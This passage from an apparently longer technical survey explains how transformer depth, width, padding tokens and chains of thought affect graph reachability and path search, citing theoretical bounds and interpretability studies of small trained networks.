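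Some heads in the construction can also read later positions, because the grid tokens take in results from the padding that follows them. Language models normally have no such heads. A model that reads only earlier positions could use a new copy of the grid and padding, placed to the right, for each round, but this would multiply the number of tokens again.

These requirements come from checking every possible midpoint for every pair. Other log-depth methods may need less, and on the chain each vertex needed only one number. But the 128-vertex figure is no evidence that an existing 32-layer model can solve such graphs from an ordinary prompt.

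Doubling also has a limit, however many tokens are available. It works because any path can be cut in the middle and the halves checked separately. The rules about Alice in the first section have a single condition each, so proofs in that logic are paths. If a rule has two conditions, such as "if Alice is warm-blooded and wet, she shivers", a proof has to establish both, each of which may take a long argument, and there is no single midpoint to cut. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that log-depth transformers cannot solve the general problem for such rules, known as Horn clauses, unless every problem solvable in polynomial time also has a very fast parallel solution, which most theorists doubt.

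### Training networks to follow long paths

Merrill and Sabharwal tested the predicted effect of depth on composing permutations, a task related to graph connectivity, rather than training a transformer on connectivity itself. In the two-row graph from the previous section, each input bit either kept the arrows in their rows or made them cross. With five rows, each column of arrows can rearrange five objects. The input is a sequence of such rearrangements, drawn from the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce, a set called $A_5$. At each position, the network must give the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far, which is the same as saying where all five paths have led.

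Every vertex in this graph has exactly one outgoing arrow, so the task tests how far a network can follow paths without having to choose between them. Even so, theorists believe fixed-depth circuits with majority gates cannot handle five rows, though they can handle two by counting the crossings. Doubling works well here because a network can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on.

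Merrill and Sabharwal trained one series of transformers with vectors of 512 numbers and between 6 and 24 layers, and another with 6 layers and vectors of 128 to 1,024 numbers. Training on long sequences from the start did not work. They began with sequences of length 2, went on to length 4, and kept doubling the length up to 128 or, for most of the later runs, 512. For each network they recorded the last position $n^*$ at which it was still at least 95% accurate. They trained several networks of each size and kept the best. The results fit two simple formulas:

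$$d = 4.8\log_2 n^* - 15.8 \qquad\qquad n^* = 7.2\log_2 w - 41.7$$

Here $d$ is the number of layers, with width fixed at 512, and $w$ is the width, with depth fixed at 6 layers. The first formula has an $r^2$ of 0.93 and the second 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

According to these formulas, going from 6 layers to 24 raises the solvable length from about 23 to about 310. Making the vectors eight times as wide, from 128 to 1,024 numbers, raises it only from about 9 to about 30. Reaching 310 with 6 layers would require a width of around $2^{49}$ by the second formula, though this figure is extrapolated from four widths and shouldn't be taken literally. Each doubling of the length requires about 4.8 more layers. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions for this kind of task use 4 layers per doubling if all layers can differ and 8 if the network repeats one block.

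This is good evidence that training can use added depth at roughly the predicted rate, at least under favourable conditions. The networks received the correct answer at every position, so they could learn short stretches before long ones. Merrill and Sabharwal kept only the best run, which shows what training can achieve but not what it usually does. They also did not examine the networks' internals, so how the networks solved the task remains open.

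Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, did look inside networks trained on a similar task. The input is a string of letters, and one "hop" means finding the previous occurrence of the current letter and moving to the letter after it. In the string

```
b a e b c a b e b d e a
```

the last letter is a. The a before it is followed by b, so one hop leads to that b. The previous b is followed by c, so two hops lead to c. Every position has a single pointer to an earlier position, and the task is to follow $k$ pointers in a row.

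Sanford and colleagues show how a transformer can do this with $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers. It uses one attention head per layer, vectors whose size does not grow with the string, and no padding tokens. As in a language model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The first layer copies the preceding letter into each position. The second finds the one-hop pointers, and each later layer doubles the number of hops the pointers cover.

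They then trained small networks of 2 to 6 layers on strings of about 100 letters, mixing tasks with up to 16 hops. The six-layer network did well on all the tasks, the five-layer network on those with up to 8 hops, and the four-layer network on those with up to 4. The three-layer network had an error rate below 1% on one or two hops but got worse quickly with more, although three layers are enough for three hops in theory.

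The attention patterns of the six-layer network resembled the construction. A head in the first layer attended to the preceding letter, one in the second layer matched the one-hop pointers almost exactly, and later heads matched pointers over several hops, with the number of hops roughly doubling. Sanford and colleagues compared patterns but did not alter activations to see whether the answers changed, so the evidence that the network relies on doubling is strong but indirect. They also note that their vectors had more entries (128) than the strings had letters, which may have let the networks solve the task in other ways. Doubling the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding one layer.

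### Layers as rounds of communication

The main result of Sanford and colleagues is a correspondence between transformers and Massively Parallel Computation, a standard model of computer clusters. In that model, the input is split across many machines, none of which has enough memory for all of it. In each round, every machine can do any computation on the data it holds and then send messages to other machines. No machine can send or receive more data in a round than fits in its memory. A method is measured by the number of rounds it takes, regardless of how much computation the machines do within each round.

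A transformer has much the same structure if we treat each position as a machine and each layer as a round. The feedforward part does the local computation, and attention passes messages between positions. Sanford and colleagues let each position compute any function of its own vector, so depth in their results measures only how many rounds of communication are needed.

Attention, however, delivers a weighted average, so if three machines send messages to the same recipient, the messages blend. Each sender therefore puts several copies of every message into different slots of its vector and marks each slot it uses. The pattern of slots guarantees that at least one copy of each message arrives in a slot that no other relevant message occupies. The recipient uses the averaged marks to identify these clean slots and ignores the others. In this way, a transformer with $R + 1$ layers can carry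 out any method that takes $R$ rounds, provided that the machines' memories are small compared with the input. If each machine can hold $s$ numbers, the vectors need a width of about $s^4$ times a logarithmic factor.

Sanford and colleagues use the correspondence to turn an existing fast method for connectivity in this model into a transformer that finds the connected parts of an undirected graph. It uses a number of layers proportional to $\log D$, where $D$ is the largest distance between two vertices in the same part. Its depth therefore depends on the length of the paths and not directly on the number of vertices. The transformer needs no padding, but its vectors have to grow as a small power of the input length, such as the tenth root. The theorem gives no exact number of layers, so it cannot replace the figures for 32 and 80 layers.

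In a message-passing graph neural network, each vertex exchanges messages only with its neighbours, so information travels one edge per layer. For some graphs, the number of layers must grow as a power of the graph's size unless the messages become very long. A transformer's positions can attend to each other whether or not an edge joins them, so the distance it can cover in the graph can double with each layer.

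The correspondence also holds in the other direction. A cluster with one machine for each pair of tokens can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to the transformer's number of layers. So a problem that takes many rounds on every such cluster also takes many layers in every transformer of moderate width.

Sanford and colleagues use this to argue that doubling is close to the fastest method possible. They rely on a conjecture about telling a single ring of $N$ vertices from two separate rings of $N/2$. Every vertex has two neighbours in both cases, so the graph looks the same within a short distance of any vertex. According to the conjecture, the number of rounds must grow at least in proportion to $\log N$. As of 2024, computer scientists knew of no faster method for machines with this little memory, but had not proved that none exists. If the conjecture is true, a transformer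 that decides connectivity needs a number of layers at least proportional to $\log D$, unless its width times its number of heads is close to $D$ or larger.

The conjecture about rings goes further than the circuit argument in the previous section. The circuit argument only rules out a fixed number of layers, so depth could still grow far more slowly than $\log N$. For example, it could grow as $\log\log N$, which is only 5 for a graph with $2^{32}$ vertices. The conjecture rules out such slow growth for models of moderate width. Neither gives the exact number of layers needed at any particular size.

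### Looking ahead during a written search

All the constructions so far find the answer in a single pass. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) instead studies a model that writes out its search as a chain of thought. The model uses depth-first search, which follows one branch until it gets stuck, then goes back and tries the next. It writes down every vertex it visits, including dead ends and returns. Each pass chooses only the next move, and only the look-ahead for that choice happens inside the model.

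Without look-ahead, the model only has to find an edge from the current vertex to one it has not visited, or go back if there is none. Ma and Sojoudi prove that, for graphs with $N$ vertices, a one-layer transformer needs a size of order $N^2$ to make even this simple choice, while a size of order $N \log N is enough with two layers. They measure size as the number of heads times the width times the bits per number, which is the amount of information that one layer of attention can bring to one position.

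The reason is that a prompt describes each edge as a source token followed by a target token. To find the edge leaving vertex 4, the last position needs the target token that comes right after a 4. But in the first layer, no target token has received any information about the token before it. The last position would have to take in enough information about all the targets to work out for itself which one follows a 4, and a dense graph has around $N^2$ edges. Ma and Sojoudi make this argument precise using a two-person game. Alice has a list of bits and sends Bob one message. Bob must then name the bit at a place in the list that Alice did not know. In the worst case, her message has to be about as long as the list. In their proof, Alice's bits determine the targets of the edges, and Bob decides which edge leaves the current vertex.

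In a two-layer model, the first layer copies each edge's source to the position of its target. One head in the second layer can then find the edges that leave the current vertex and cancel the targets that the model has already visited. Another head assigns a lower score to going back, so the model backtracks only when no new vertex is available.

Further layers add look-ahead. In Ma and Sojoudi's construction, each edge in the prompt stores which vertices are reachable from its source and from its target within some distance. The first layer copies the endpoints and the goal, the second finds everything within one step, each middle layer doubles the distance, and the last layer chooses the move. With $k$ layers, for any $k$ from 3 upwards, the model can recognise a next vertex that lies on a path to the goal of at most

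$$L = 1 + 2^{k-3}$$

edges, counted from the current vertex. Three layers see 2 edges ahead, four see 3, five see 5 and eight see 33.

In the eight-vertex graph, one more layer can shorten the model's route from eleven moves to three. The start is again 4, but the goal is now 6, three edges away through 7 and 1. When several moves are equally good by its rule, the model takes the lowest-numbered vertex. With three layers it sees only 2 edges ahead, so it cannot detect 6 and tries vertex 2 first. It then writes 4, 2, 3, 5, 8, 5, 3, 2, 4, 7, 1, 6. With four layers it sees that 6 can be reached through 7 and writes 4, 7, 1, 6.

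The model doesn't always find the shortest path, because it only checks whether the goal is close enough and does not compare distances. If the goal is 8, the four-layer model moves correctly from 4 to 2. From there, 3 and 5 are both close enough to the goal, and the model takes the longer path through 3 because 3 is the lower number. Ma and Sojoudi calculate how much searching a model would save if it always chose the closest vertex, but they do not show that their construction can do this.

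Ma and Sojoudi's construction needs one layer for each doubling of distance, where Merrill and Sabharwal's needs two, and it needs no padding. However, its vectors must have several entries for every vertex in the graph, and edges must again be able to read information from later in the prompt. It also needs very large numbers. The model stores how many ways it has found to reach each vertex, and each doubling multiplies these counts together, so the bits needed to store them roughly double with each added layer. For 128 vertices and eight layers, Ma and Sojoudi's bound on the counts is about $2^{466}$, while models in use have 16 or 32 bits per number. Merrill and Sabharwal avoid this growth by turning every result back into a 0 or a 1 after each round.

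Ma and Sojoudi also prove that gradient descent, in an idealised continuous form, can find the weights for depth-first search, but only for the two-layer model without look-ahead. They fix the first layer and train only the part of the second that decides where to attend, starting from specially chosen values. Trained on one small graph with its vertices renumbered in every possible way, the model learns a rule that works on all graphs with the same number of vertices. In an experiment with 16 vertices, it eventually chose valid moves in all 64,325 test situations from 300 random graphs. Ma and Sojoudi built the look-ahead networks with three or more layers by hand, without training.

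## What width, padding tokens and extra steps can replace

The constructions in the previous section use extra layers to follow a path further. A designer could instead widen the vectors, add padding tokens, or let the model run several passes before it answers. How well these substitutes work depends largely on how much information attention can move at once. Theorists can limit that amount by counting bits, without relying on any conjecture about circuits.

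### A graph split between two people

*Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024) derives a limit for one-layer transformers by dividing a graph between two imaginary people, Alice and Bob. The graph has three columns of $r$ vertices between the start and the goal. The start has an edge to every vertex in the first column, and every vertex in the last column has an edge to the goal. Only Alice knows which rows have an edge between the first and second columns, and only Bob knows which rows have one between the second and third. A path from start to goal exists exactly when some row has both edges.

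Suppose there are three rows, Alice has edges in rows 1 and 3, and Bob has edges in rows 1 and 2. Row 1 is complete, so the goal is reachable. Without Alice's edge in row 1, the goal would be unreachable. Neither person can tell alone whether the goal is reachable, and by a classic theorem about communication, they must exchange at least $r$ bits in the worst case to determine this.

A one-layer transformer would give them a way to do it. The prompt has one token per vertex and per edge, and its last token asks the question. The last position takes a weighted average over all the tokens, and in the first layer each token's contribution depends only on that token and the question. Alice can therefore work out her edges' share of the average by herself. For each head, she sends Bob a vector of $m$ numbers and the total weight of her tokens. Bob adds the rest and runs the remainder of the network.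 With $H$ heads and $p$ bits per number, her message has

$$H(m+1)p \text{ bits.}$$

If the transformer answers correctly on every such graph, this number must be at least $r$. The prompt has $N = 7r + 3$ tokens, and numbers in this setting have about $\log N$ bits. So the number of heads times the dimension must grow at least in proportion to $N/\log N$.

For a layer with 8 heads of 16 numbers each, at 16 bits per number, Alice's message is 8 × 17 × 16 = 2,176 bits long. With 2,177 rows, a prompt of 15,242 tokens, this layer must give the wrong answer on some graph, whatever its weights are.

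Every path in these graphs has only four edges. Constant-depth circuits can check for paths of a fixed length, so the circuit argument does not show that this task is hard. One layer fails because too little information reaches the last position. The same limit holds for finding the length of a shortest path, because with an added five-edge detour, the distance is four if a path exists and five otherwise. It also holds for detecting cycles, because an extra edge from start to goal closes a cycle exactly when a path exists. Ma and Sojoudi's one-layer bound for written search comes from a similar two-person argument.

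The argument does not extend directly to a second layer. After the first layer, the vectors at Bob's tokens may already contain information about Alice's edges, so the count has to include what every position receives, not only what the last one receives.

### Retrieval, parallelizable and search tasks

Sanford and colleagues sort graph problems by the size of the transformer that can solve them. In this simplified version of their table, $N$ is proportional to the number of vertices plus edges, and $\epsilon$ can be any positive constant.

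| Class | Examples | Layers | Width | Padding tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Number of vertices, degree of a vertex, whether an edge exists | 1 | about $\log N$ | none |
| Parallelizable | Undirected reachability, cycle check | about $\log N$ | $N^{\epsilon}$ | up to almost $N^4$ |
| Parallelizable, without padding | The same | about $\log N$ | $N^{1/2+\epsilon}$ | none |
| Search | Shortest path, directed reachability, diameter | about $\log N$ | $N^{1/2+\epsilon}$ | none |

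Retrieval tasks require one look-up or one count. To count the vertices of the eight-vertex example graph, the question token attends equally to itself and the eight vertex tokens. It receives a 1 from itself and a 0 from each vertex token, so the average is 1/9. The feedforward part turns this into 9 and subtracts 1 to get 8.

The other two names, "parallelizable" and "search", come from complexity theory and do not describe how a network works. "Parallelizable" tasks are equivalent to undirected reachability and "search" tasks to shortest path, meaning that equivalent tasks can be converted into each other in a fixed number of communication rounds. A transformer for one search task can therefore be turned into one for any other by adding a fixed number of layers and some padding. Shortest path is in the same class as directed reachability even on undirected graphs, as the earlier construction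 with columns of copied vertices showed.

Padding can make up for narrow vectors, but it may take a very large number of padding tokens. For a graph of 10,000 tokens, and ignoring constant factors, the version without padding needs vectors of somewhat more than 100 numbers, while the narrow version may need close to $10^{16}$ padding tokens. Sanford and colleagues did not know whether padding could also replace width for search tasks. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that it can for directed reachability, using $n^3$ padding tokens and vectors that do not grow with the graph.

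If the conjecture about telling one ring from two is true, padding cannot replace layers. Every parallelizable task would then need a number of layers at least proportional to $\log N$, even with polynomially many padding tokens, as long as the width times the number of heads stays below $N^c$ for some fixed $c < 1$. Some tasks outside these classes need fewer layers. For example, a transformer with enough padding can count the triangles in a graph using about $\log\log N$ layers.

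Sanford and colleagues also trained transformers on a benchmark of random graphs with 5 to 20 vertices. They trained small models, with at most 60 million parameters, from scratch. They also took T5, a pre-trained Google model with 11 billion parameters, and trained it further on 1,000 examples per task. They compared these models with published scores for larger language models that were only prompted. The table shows accuracy in per cent, using the best of five prompting methods for each task.

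| Task | Best prompt | Small, 1,000 examples | Small, 100,000 examples | T5, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vertices | 27.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Edge existence | 44.5 | 67.6 | 96.1 | 100.0 |
| Degree of a vertex | 29.2 | 31.5 | 91.7 | 68.8 |
| Connectivity | 84.9 | 92.9 | 98.0 | 98.4 |
| Cycle check | 76.0 | 97.1 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Shortest path | 40.4 | 57.4 | 97.2 | 92.8 |

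The prompted scores are from 2024 or earlier and do not indicate what current models can do. Scores were low even for counting vertices, which one small layer can express, so a lack of layers cannot explain the low scores. Asking for a chain of thought lowered the connectivity score from 84.9% to 73.5% without solved examples in the prompt, and from 79.4% to 45.2% with them.

The trained models' results do not follow the hierarchy closely either. With 1,000 training examples, the small model did far better on connectivity than on the degree of a vertex, although computing the degree takes only one layer. Sanford and colleagues take T5's score on shortest paths as a sign that the task requires a very large model, but their small model scored higher after training on 100,000 examples. Connectivity is also a weak test on these graphs, because they average about 12 vertices and 37 edges, so most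 paths are short. One graph neural network in the comparison scored 83.8% with both 1,000 and 100,000 training graphs, as one would expect if it had learned to give the more common answer every time.

### Fixed depth and growing width

In *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks*, Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues (2025) keep the number of layers fixed and ask how wide the vectors must be. Their prompt has one token per vertex, and the token for vertex $i$ contains row $i$ of the adjacency matrix. In the table, $n$ is the number of vertices.

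| Task | Width that is enough at fixed depth | Known lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of each vertex | about $\log n$ | |
| Finding two vertices with edges in both directions, at most $d$ edges per vertex | about $d\log n$ | about $d$ |
| The same without a limit on edges | about $n$ | about $n$ |
| One ring or two | about $n$ | nearly $n$, if the ring conjecture is true |
| Connectivity of any undirected graph | about $n\log^3 n$, with a small chance of error | nearly $n$, if the ring conjecture is true |
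| Counting copies of a given graph with $k$ vertices | about $n^{2-1/k}$ | |
| Checking an Eulerian cycle | about $n^2$ | nearly $n^2$, if the ring conjecture is true |
| Any question about the graph | about $n^2$ | |

The lower bounds omit logarithmic factors. Those that assume the ring conjecture apply to networks whose depth grows more slowly than $\log n$.

Each vertex in a ring has exactly two neighbours, so the first layer can shorten its row to three numbers, one for the vertex and one for each neighbour. The network writes them into that vertex's slot in a vector of $3n$ numbers and leaves the other slots at zero. In the second layer, every position attends equally to all positions and multiplies the average by $n$. The slots don't overlap, so the result is a single vector listing every edge. The feedforward part then decides whether the edges form one ring or two.

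A general graph can have far more edges than a vector of about $n$ numbers can list. For connectivity, Yehudai and colleagues outline a method that compresses each row with a random matrix. With high probability, the compressed rows keep enough information to tell whether the graph is connected. If the vectors have about $n^2$ entries, no compression is needed, and the feedforward part can answer any question about the graph.

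The limit for edges in both directions requires no conjecture. Alice holds the edges from one half of the vertices to the other, and Bob holds those going back. With $n$ vertices in each half, each of them has $n^2$ bits, and they need to know whether any edge of Alice's has its reverse among Bob's. In each layer, the tokens of one person receive about $nmHp$ bits from those of the other. Over $L$ layers, this has to add up to about $n^2$, so

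$$mHpL \text{ must be at least proportional to } n.$$

If the width is smaller than $n$ by a factor of $n^{\epsilon}$, and the number of heads and the precision grow only logarithmically, the number of layers has to grow roughly as $n^{\epsilon}$, so logarithmic depth is not enough. The task only asks whether two edges join the same nodes in opposite directions. It appears to need more depth than reachability because the prompt format puts up to $n$ edges into one token, which is more than a narrow network can store there. If each edge had its own token, the token for an edge from $u$ to $v$ could look up the edge from $v$ to $u$ in one layer, and another layer could check whether any look-up had succeeded.

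An Eulerian cycle uses every edge of a graph exactly once. In this version, the prompt also specifies which edge follows which, and the transformer must decide whether these links join all the edges into one cycle. To show that this needs nearly $n^2$ width, Yehudai and colleagues take a ring problem with about $n^2/2$ vertices and merge the vertices into $n$ groups, keeping all the edges. The merged graph has only $n$ vertices, but the transformer must still solve the original, much larger ring problem.

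The experiments used networks with about 100,000 parameters, ranging from one layer with vectors of 125 numbers to ten layers with vectors of 40. All were about equally accurate at deciding whether graphs with 50 or 100 vertices were connected, and the shallow ones trained and ran faster. But this is weak evidence about how well they handle long paths. Some of the disconnected graphs were random graphs with a lower edge probability than the connected ones, and others consisted of communities with no edges between them. A network may therefore have been able to classify many of the graphs by density or other local features, without following any path.

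### What the feedforward part may compute

In one result, a two-layer transformer solves any graph problem, while the circuit argument shows that transformers with fixed depth and polynomial width cannot compute anything outside TC0. Both results hold without contradiction because they allow different feedforward parts.

Yehudai and colleagues let the feedforward part compute any function of the vector at its position. In the method for rings, attention only collects the edges, and the feedforward part runs the entire connectivity algorithm. They argue that a network of polynomial size can do this because fast algorithms for connectivity exist. But that network may be deep, because an algorithm with many successive steps becomes a feedforward network with many layers, and these do not count towards the transformer's two layers.

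Merrill and Sabharwal's truth tables also cover arbitrary functions, but only when each position holds about $\log n$ bits. For wide vectors, their result requires an ordinary feedforward network, with a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear steps. If the feedforward network for rings had a fixed number of layers and polynomial size, the whole transformer would fit into a TC0 circuit. A problem that is complete for L would then be in TC0, which most theorists consider impossible.

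The upper bounds in this hierarchy therefore don't show that a standard two-layer transformer can decide connectivity if it is wide enough. Its feedforward part has a couple of matrix multiplications with a nonlinear step between them, and would have to be enormous to replace a long algorithm. The lower bounds hold even if each position can compute any function of what it has received, so they also hold for every real feedforward part. Sanford and colleagues make the same assumption for their results on logarithmic depth, and they name bounded feedforward parts as a subject for further research.

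### Composing functions with one layer too few

The bounds for several layers have so far depended on the ring conjecture or on packing a whole row of the matrix into one token. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves an unconditional bound for any fixed number of layers, in transformers where each position reads only itself and earlier positions, as in a language model.

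Their task is to apply $L$ functions one after another. The prompt lists each function as a table, with the last function first, followed by a starting value and a query. For two functions, the answer is

$$i_1 = f_1(i_0), \qquad i_2 = f_2(w, i_1),$$

where $i_0$ is the starting value and $w$ is the query. If $i_0 = 3$, $f_1(3) = 5$ and $w = 2$, the answer is the entry for the pair (2, 5) in the table for $f_2$. This amounts to following a path of two arrows, where $w$ helps to choose the second.

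Three layers can do this with one look-up each. The final position, which holds the query, gets the 3, then the 5, then the answer. In general, $L + 1$ layers are enough for $L$ functions, with vectors whose dimension grows only as a power of $\log n$, where $n$ is now the length of the prompt.

With doubling, about $\log L$ layers would be enough if every position could attend to the whole prompt. The tokens for $f_1$ come after the table for $f_2$, so each could look up the next step in advance. But that lookup requires $w$, which appears only at the end of the prompt, where these tokens cannot attend to it.

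Chen and colleagues show that $L$ layers are not enough unless the network is large compared with the prompt. Their proof again divides the prompt among people, with one person holding each table, one the starting value and one the query. They communicate in one round per layer. In each round, a person holding a later part of the prompt can question those with earlier parts, and receives about $2Hdp$ bits for each token they hold, where $d$ is the dimension of a head. Those who answer then forget the question, because earlier positions cannot read later ones. The earlier tables are much longer, so the answers can contain only a small part of their contents.

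The proof constructs, after each round, a large collection of possible earlier tables that would have produced the same answers. After $L$ rounds, this collection still contains two versions of the last function that give different results for some starting value and query. The final position has received the same messages in both cases, so its output must be wrong in one of them.

The proof depends on each position being unable to attend to later ones. Chen and colleagues explain that a similar bound for transformers whose positions attend to the whole prompt would settle long-open questions about threshold circuits. Their result covers only networks that are very narrow compared with the prompt's length, so it doesn't prove that TC0 is smaller than NL.

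How narrow they have to be is clear from the theorem's condition, which is

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad n \ge (Hdp)^{16^L}.$$

The prompt length must therefore be at least the 16th power of $Hdp$ for one layer, the 256th for two and the 4,096th for three. The layer in the first example has 8 heads of 16 numbers at 16 bits each, so $Hdp$ is 2,048 and the one-layer bound takes effect at $2048^{16}$ tokens, or about $10^{53}$. This figure is too low, because the theorem assumes that each number has at least $\log n$ bits, and 16 bits can distinguish only 65,536 positions. If the precision grows with the prompt as required, the length rises to about $10^{72}$ tokens for one layer and $10^{1485}$ for two.

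The exact construction in the paper is less extreme for two layers. Its prompt length is about $2^{448}$ times the 112th power of $Hdp$, or about $10^{751}$ tokens for the same network. No computer could process such a prompt, so the theorem does not imply that any existing model will fail at a length it can accept. The two-person argument above rules out a layer of this size at 15,242 tokens, but it applies only to a single layer. Chen and colleagues prove that, for every fixed number of layers, adding one more can enormously reduce the width needed for some task. The prompt lengths are this large because the proof uses loose bounds at each layer, and real networks may well fail on much shorter prompts.

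### Extra positions and extra passes

Chen and colleagues note that one layer is enough for their task if the model can write its intermediate results. The model writes $i_0$, $i_1$ and so on, looking up one value in each pass. Blank tokens would not help in the same way, because the model processes all of them in the same pass. The table compares what each resource adds for reachability on a graph with $n$ vertices, for a model with an ordinary feedforward part.

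| Resource | New serial steps | Effect on reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Wider vectors or padding tokens, up to a polynomial in $n$ | None | Remains outside reach at fixed depth, if TC0 is smaller than NL |
| More layers | One per layer | About $\log n$ layers are enough, with padding |
| About $\log n$ written tokens from a fixed vocabulary | One pass per token | Remains outside reach at fixed depth, under the same assumption |
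| A written search | One pass per token | Solvable, with at most about $2n$ moves for depth-first search |
| Continuous thoughts | One pass per thought | Solvable, with about as many thoughts as the longest distance from the start |

Padding suits problems that break up into many independent checks. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small transformers to tell whether any three items in a list add up to zero. With a row of dots between the question and the answer, the models solved instances that they could not solve without it. A model can check different combinations at different dots, since no check depends on another. Finding a long path doesn't break up this way, because the model has to join short stretches before it can use them in longer ones. The models also had difficulty learning to use the dots, and needed training examples with written steps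 suited to parallel computation. A model that has only seen ordinary chains of thought may therefore gain nothing from blank tokens.

Written tokens add serial steps, but Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a chain of thought of logarithmic length does not take a transformer of fixed depth beyond TC0. A circuit can try every possible text of that length. If the vocabulary had only two symbols, a prompt of a million tokens would allow about 20 written tokens, which makes only about a million possible texts. Since each candidate text is already complete, the circuit can check every position in every text at the same time, testing whether the model would have written that token after the ones before it. If the model always chooses its most probable token, exactly one text passes every check, and the circuit reads the answer from that text.

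For any fixed vocabulary, the number of texts is polynomial in $n$, and a larger vocabulary only raises the exponent. The argument fails if the tokens name vertices, because the vocabulary then grows with the graph. With a million vertices, 20 such tokens hold about 400 bits, which allows about $2^{400}$ different texts. The argument also fails for longer texts. The amount of information passed from one step to the next therefore matters, as well as the number of steps.

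Longer chains of thought are much more powerful. Earlier work, recounted by Chen and colleagues, showed that transformers with a polynomially long chain of thought can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm, including every standard method for reachability. Depth-first search needs relatively few tokens because it enters each vertex once and backtracks from it at most once. For $n$ vertices, it makes at most $2(n-1)$ moves, or 14 for the eight-vertex graph. Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer construction writes out a search of this kind, although its vectors must grow with the graph. Each written token names only one vertex, so the model must explore branches one at a time.

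Continuous thoughts remove this limit. The model feeds the final vector of each pass back in as the next input instead of choosing a token, so information can go from the top layer to the bottom one without passing through text. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reasoning by Superposition* that a two-layer transformer can decide directed reachability with $D$ such thoughts, where $D$ is the graph's diameter, the largest distance from a vertex to another reachable from it. In their construction, each thought is a sum of vectors for all the vertices reached so far.

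In the eight-vertex graph, the first thought holds only the start, 4. The first step adds 7 and 2, the second adds 1, 5 and 3, and the third adds 6 and 8. A model that had to write a token after 4 would need to pick 7 or 2, but the vector keeps both branches. This is a breadth-first search, which explores all vertices at one distance from the start before going on to the next distance.

Zhu and colleagues cite a bound for ordinary chains of thought that grows with the square of the number of vertices, $n$. Depth-first search reduces that to about $2n$ moves, which can still be far more than the number of continuous thoughts needed. In a graph with 1,000 vertices, all within 10 steps of the start, 10 continuous thoughts are enough to reach every vertex, while a written depth-first search may take almost 2,000 moves. Continuous thoughts save little on a single long chain, because each one extends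 the search by one edge rather than doubling the distance as the layers in the previous section do.

The vector must also have at least $n$ bits to represent any subset of a graph's $n$ vertices, so either its width or its precision has to grow with the graph. For 1,000 vertices, that is only 63 numbers of 16 bits, but the network must also read the set back through its attention layers, which is harder than storing it. Zhu and colleagues report that networks trained with continuous thoughts learned to hold several branches at once without explicit supervision to explore in parallel.

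## Search algorithms found in trained transformers

The constructions so far show what a transformer can do with suitable weights. To find out what transformers learn in practice, researchers have trained small ones to find paths and then worked out how they do it. Several of these networks follow paths in a recognisable way, and they differ mainly in how far each extra layer extends the search.

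### Climbing a tree one edge per layer

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a network trained to find paths in random binary trees with 16 vertices. The prompt lists the edges, then the goal, then the root, and the network writes the path from root to goal, one vertex per pass. The goal is always a leaf (a vertex with no outgoing edges). Every vertex except the root has exactly one parent, so the path back from the goal to the root never branches. The network has 6 layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. By the paper's formula, there are about 2 × 10²⁰ such trees with numbered vertices, so the network cannot have memorised the answers.

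In one of their example trees, the root is 9 and the goal is 11:

```
9 → 1 → 5 → 13 → 15 → 0 → 6 → 12 → 10 → 11
9 → 7 → 8 → 14 → 4 → 3 → 2
```

The first pass has to choose between 1 and 7. The network's first layer copies the source of each edge to the position of its target, and copies the goal to the last position. In each later layer, the head at the last position finds the edge that ends at the most recently reached vertex and copies that edge's source. Here, layer 2 would find 10, layer 3 would find 12, and layer 6 would reach 15. Brinkmann and colleagues call these heads deduction heads and the procedure backward chaining. With six layers, the procedure covers at most five edges.

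They tested this account with causal scrubbing. If the head in layer 3 only writes the vertex two edges above the goal, its output could be swapped for its output on a different tree with the same vertex in that position, and the network should work equally well. They made such swaps, and the network kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges. On longer paths, the account still fitted the first four layers, but the heads in the last two did something else.

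The goal in the example is nine edges from the root, too far for a single climb, so the network runs further climbs at positions with no useful content of their own, such as commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. Each climb starts from a vertex determined mostly by the token's place in the prompt, and happens before the network has read the goal. In the example, three layers of climbing take the last position from vertex 11 to vertex 6. In the same three layers, a register token that started at 6 would reach 13, and one that started at 13 would reach 9. The last two layers can join such stretches.

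A probe could read these stretches from the register tokens with an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. To check whether the network uses them, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the register tokens' activations with activations from other trees. This made no difference when the goal was up to four edges away, hardly any difference at five, and a large difference beyond that.

The last two layers also apply a simple rule that favours children of the current vertex that have children themselves. If one child is a leaf and is not the goal, this rule correctly eliminates it. If both have children, as 1 and 7 do here, the rule is only a guess. The network applies it by reading every edge except those that leave the current vertex. Each of these edges raises the score of its source and lowers the score of its target. For most vertices with children, the two effects roughly cancel out, but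 nothing lowers the scores of the current vertex's children. The evidence for this rule comes mainly from probes and the weights of the two heads.

So interventions support both the backward chaining and the use of register tokens. Backward chaining also meets the first section's definition of search, since it finds which first step leads to the goal. It only barely meets it, because each vertex has a single parent and so there is only one route up from the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues also trained on shuffled edge lists but analysed only prompts that list the edges from the leaves upwards. They report that other orders seem to involve similar mechanisms.

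### Three kinds of training graphs

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues studied graphs in which a vertex can have several parents and several children. The graphs are acyclic, so following the arrows never leads back to the same vertex. The goal is always reachable from the start, and the network has to name the next hop in one pass. Any next hop that lies on a path to the goal counts as correct. The lookahead, as in the first section, is the length of the path to the goal or of the longest competing path, whichever is smaller.

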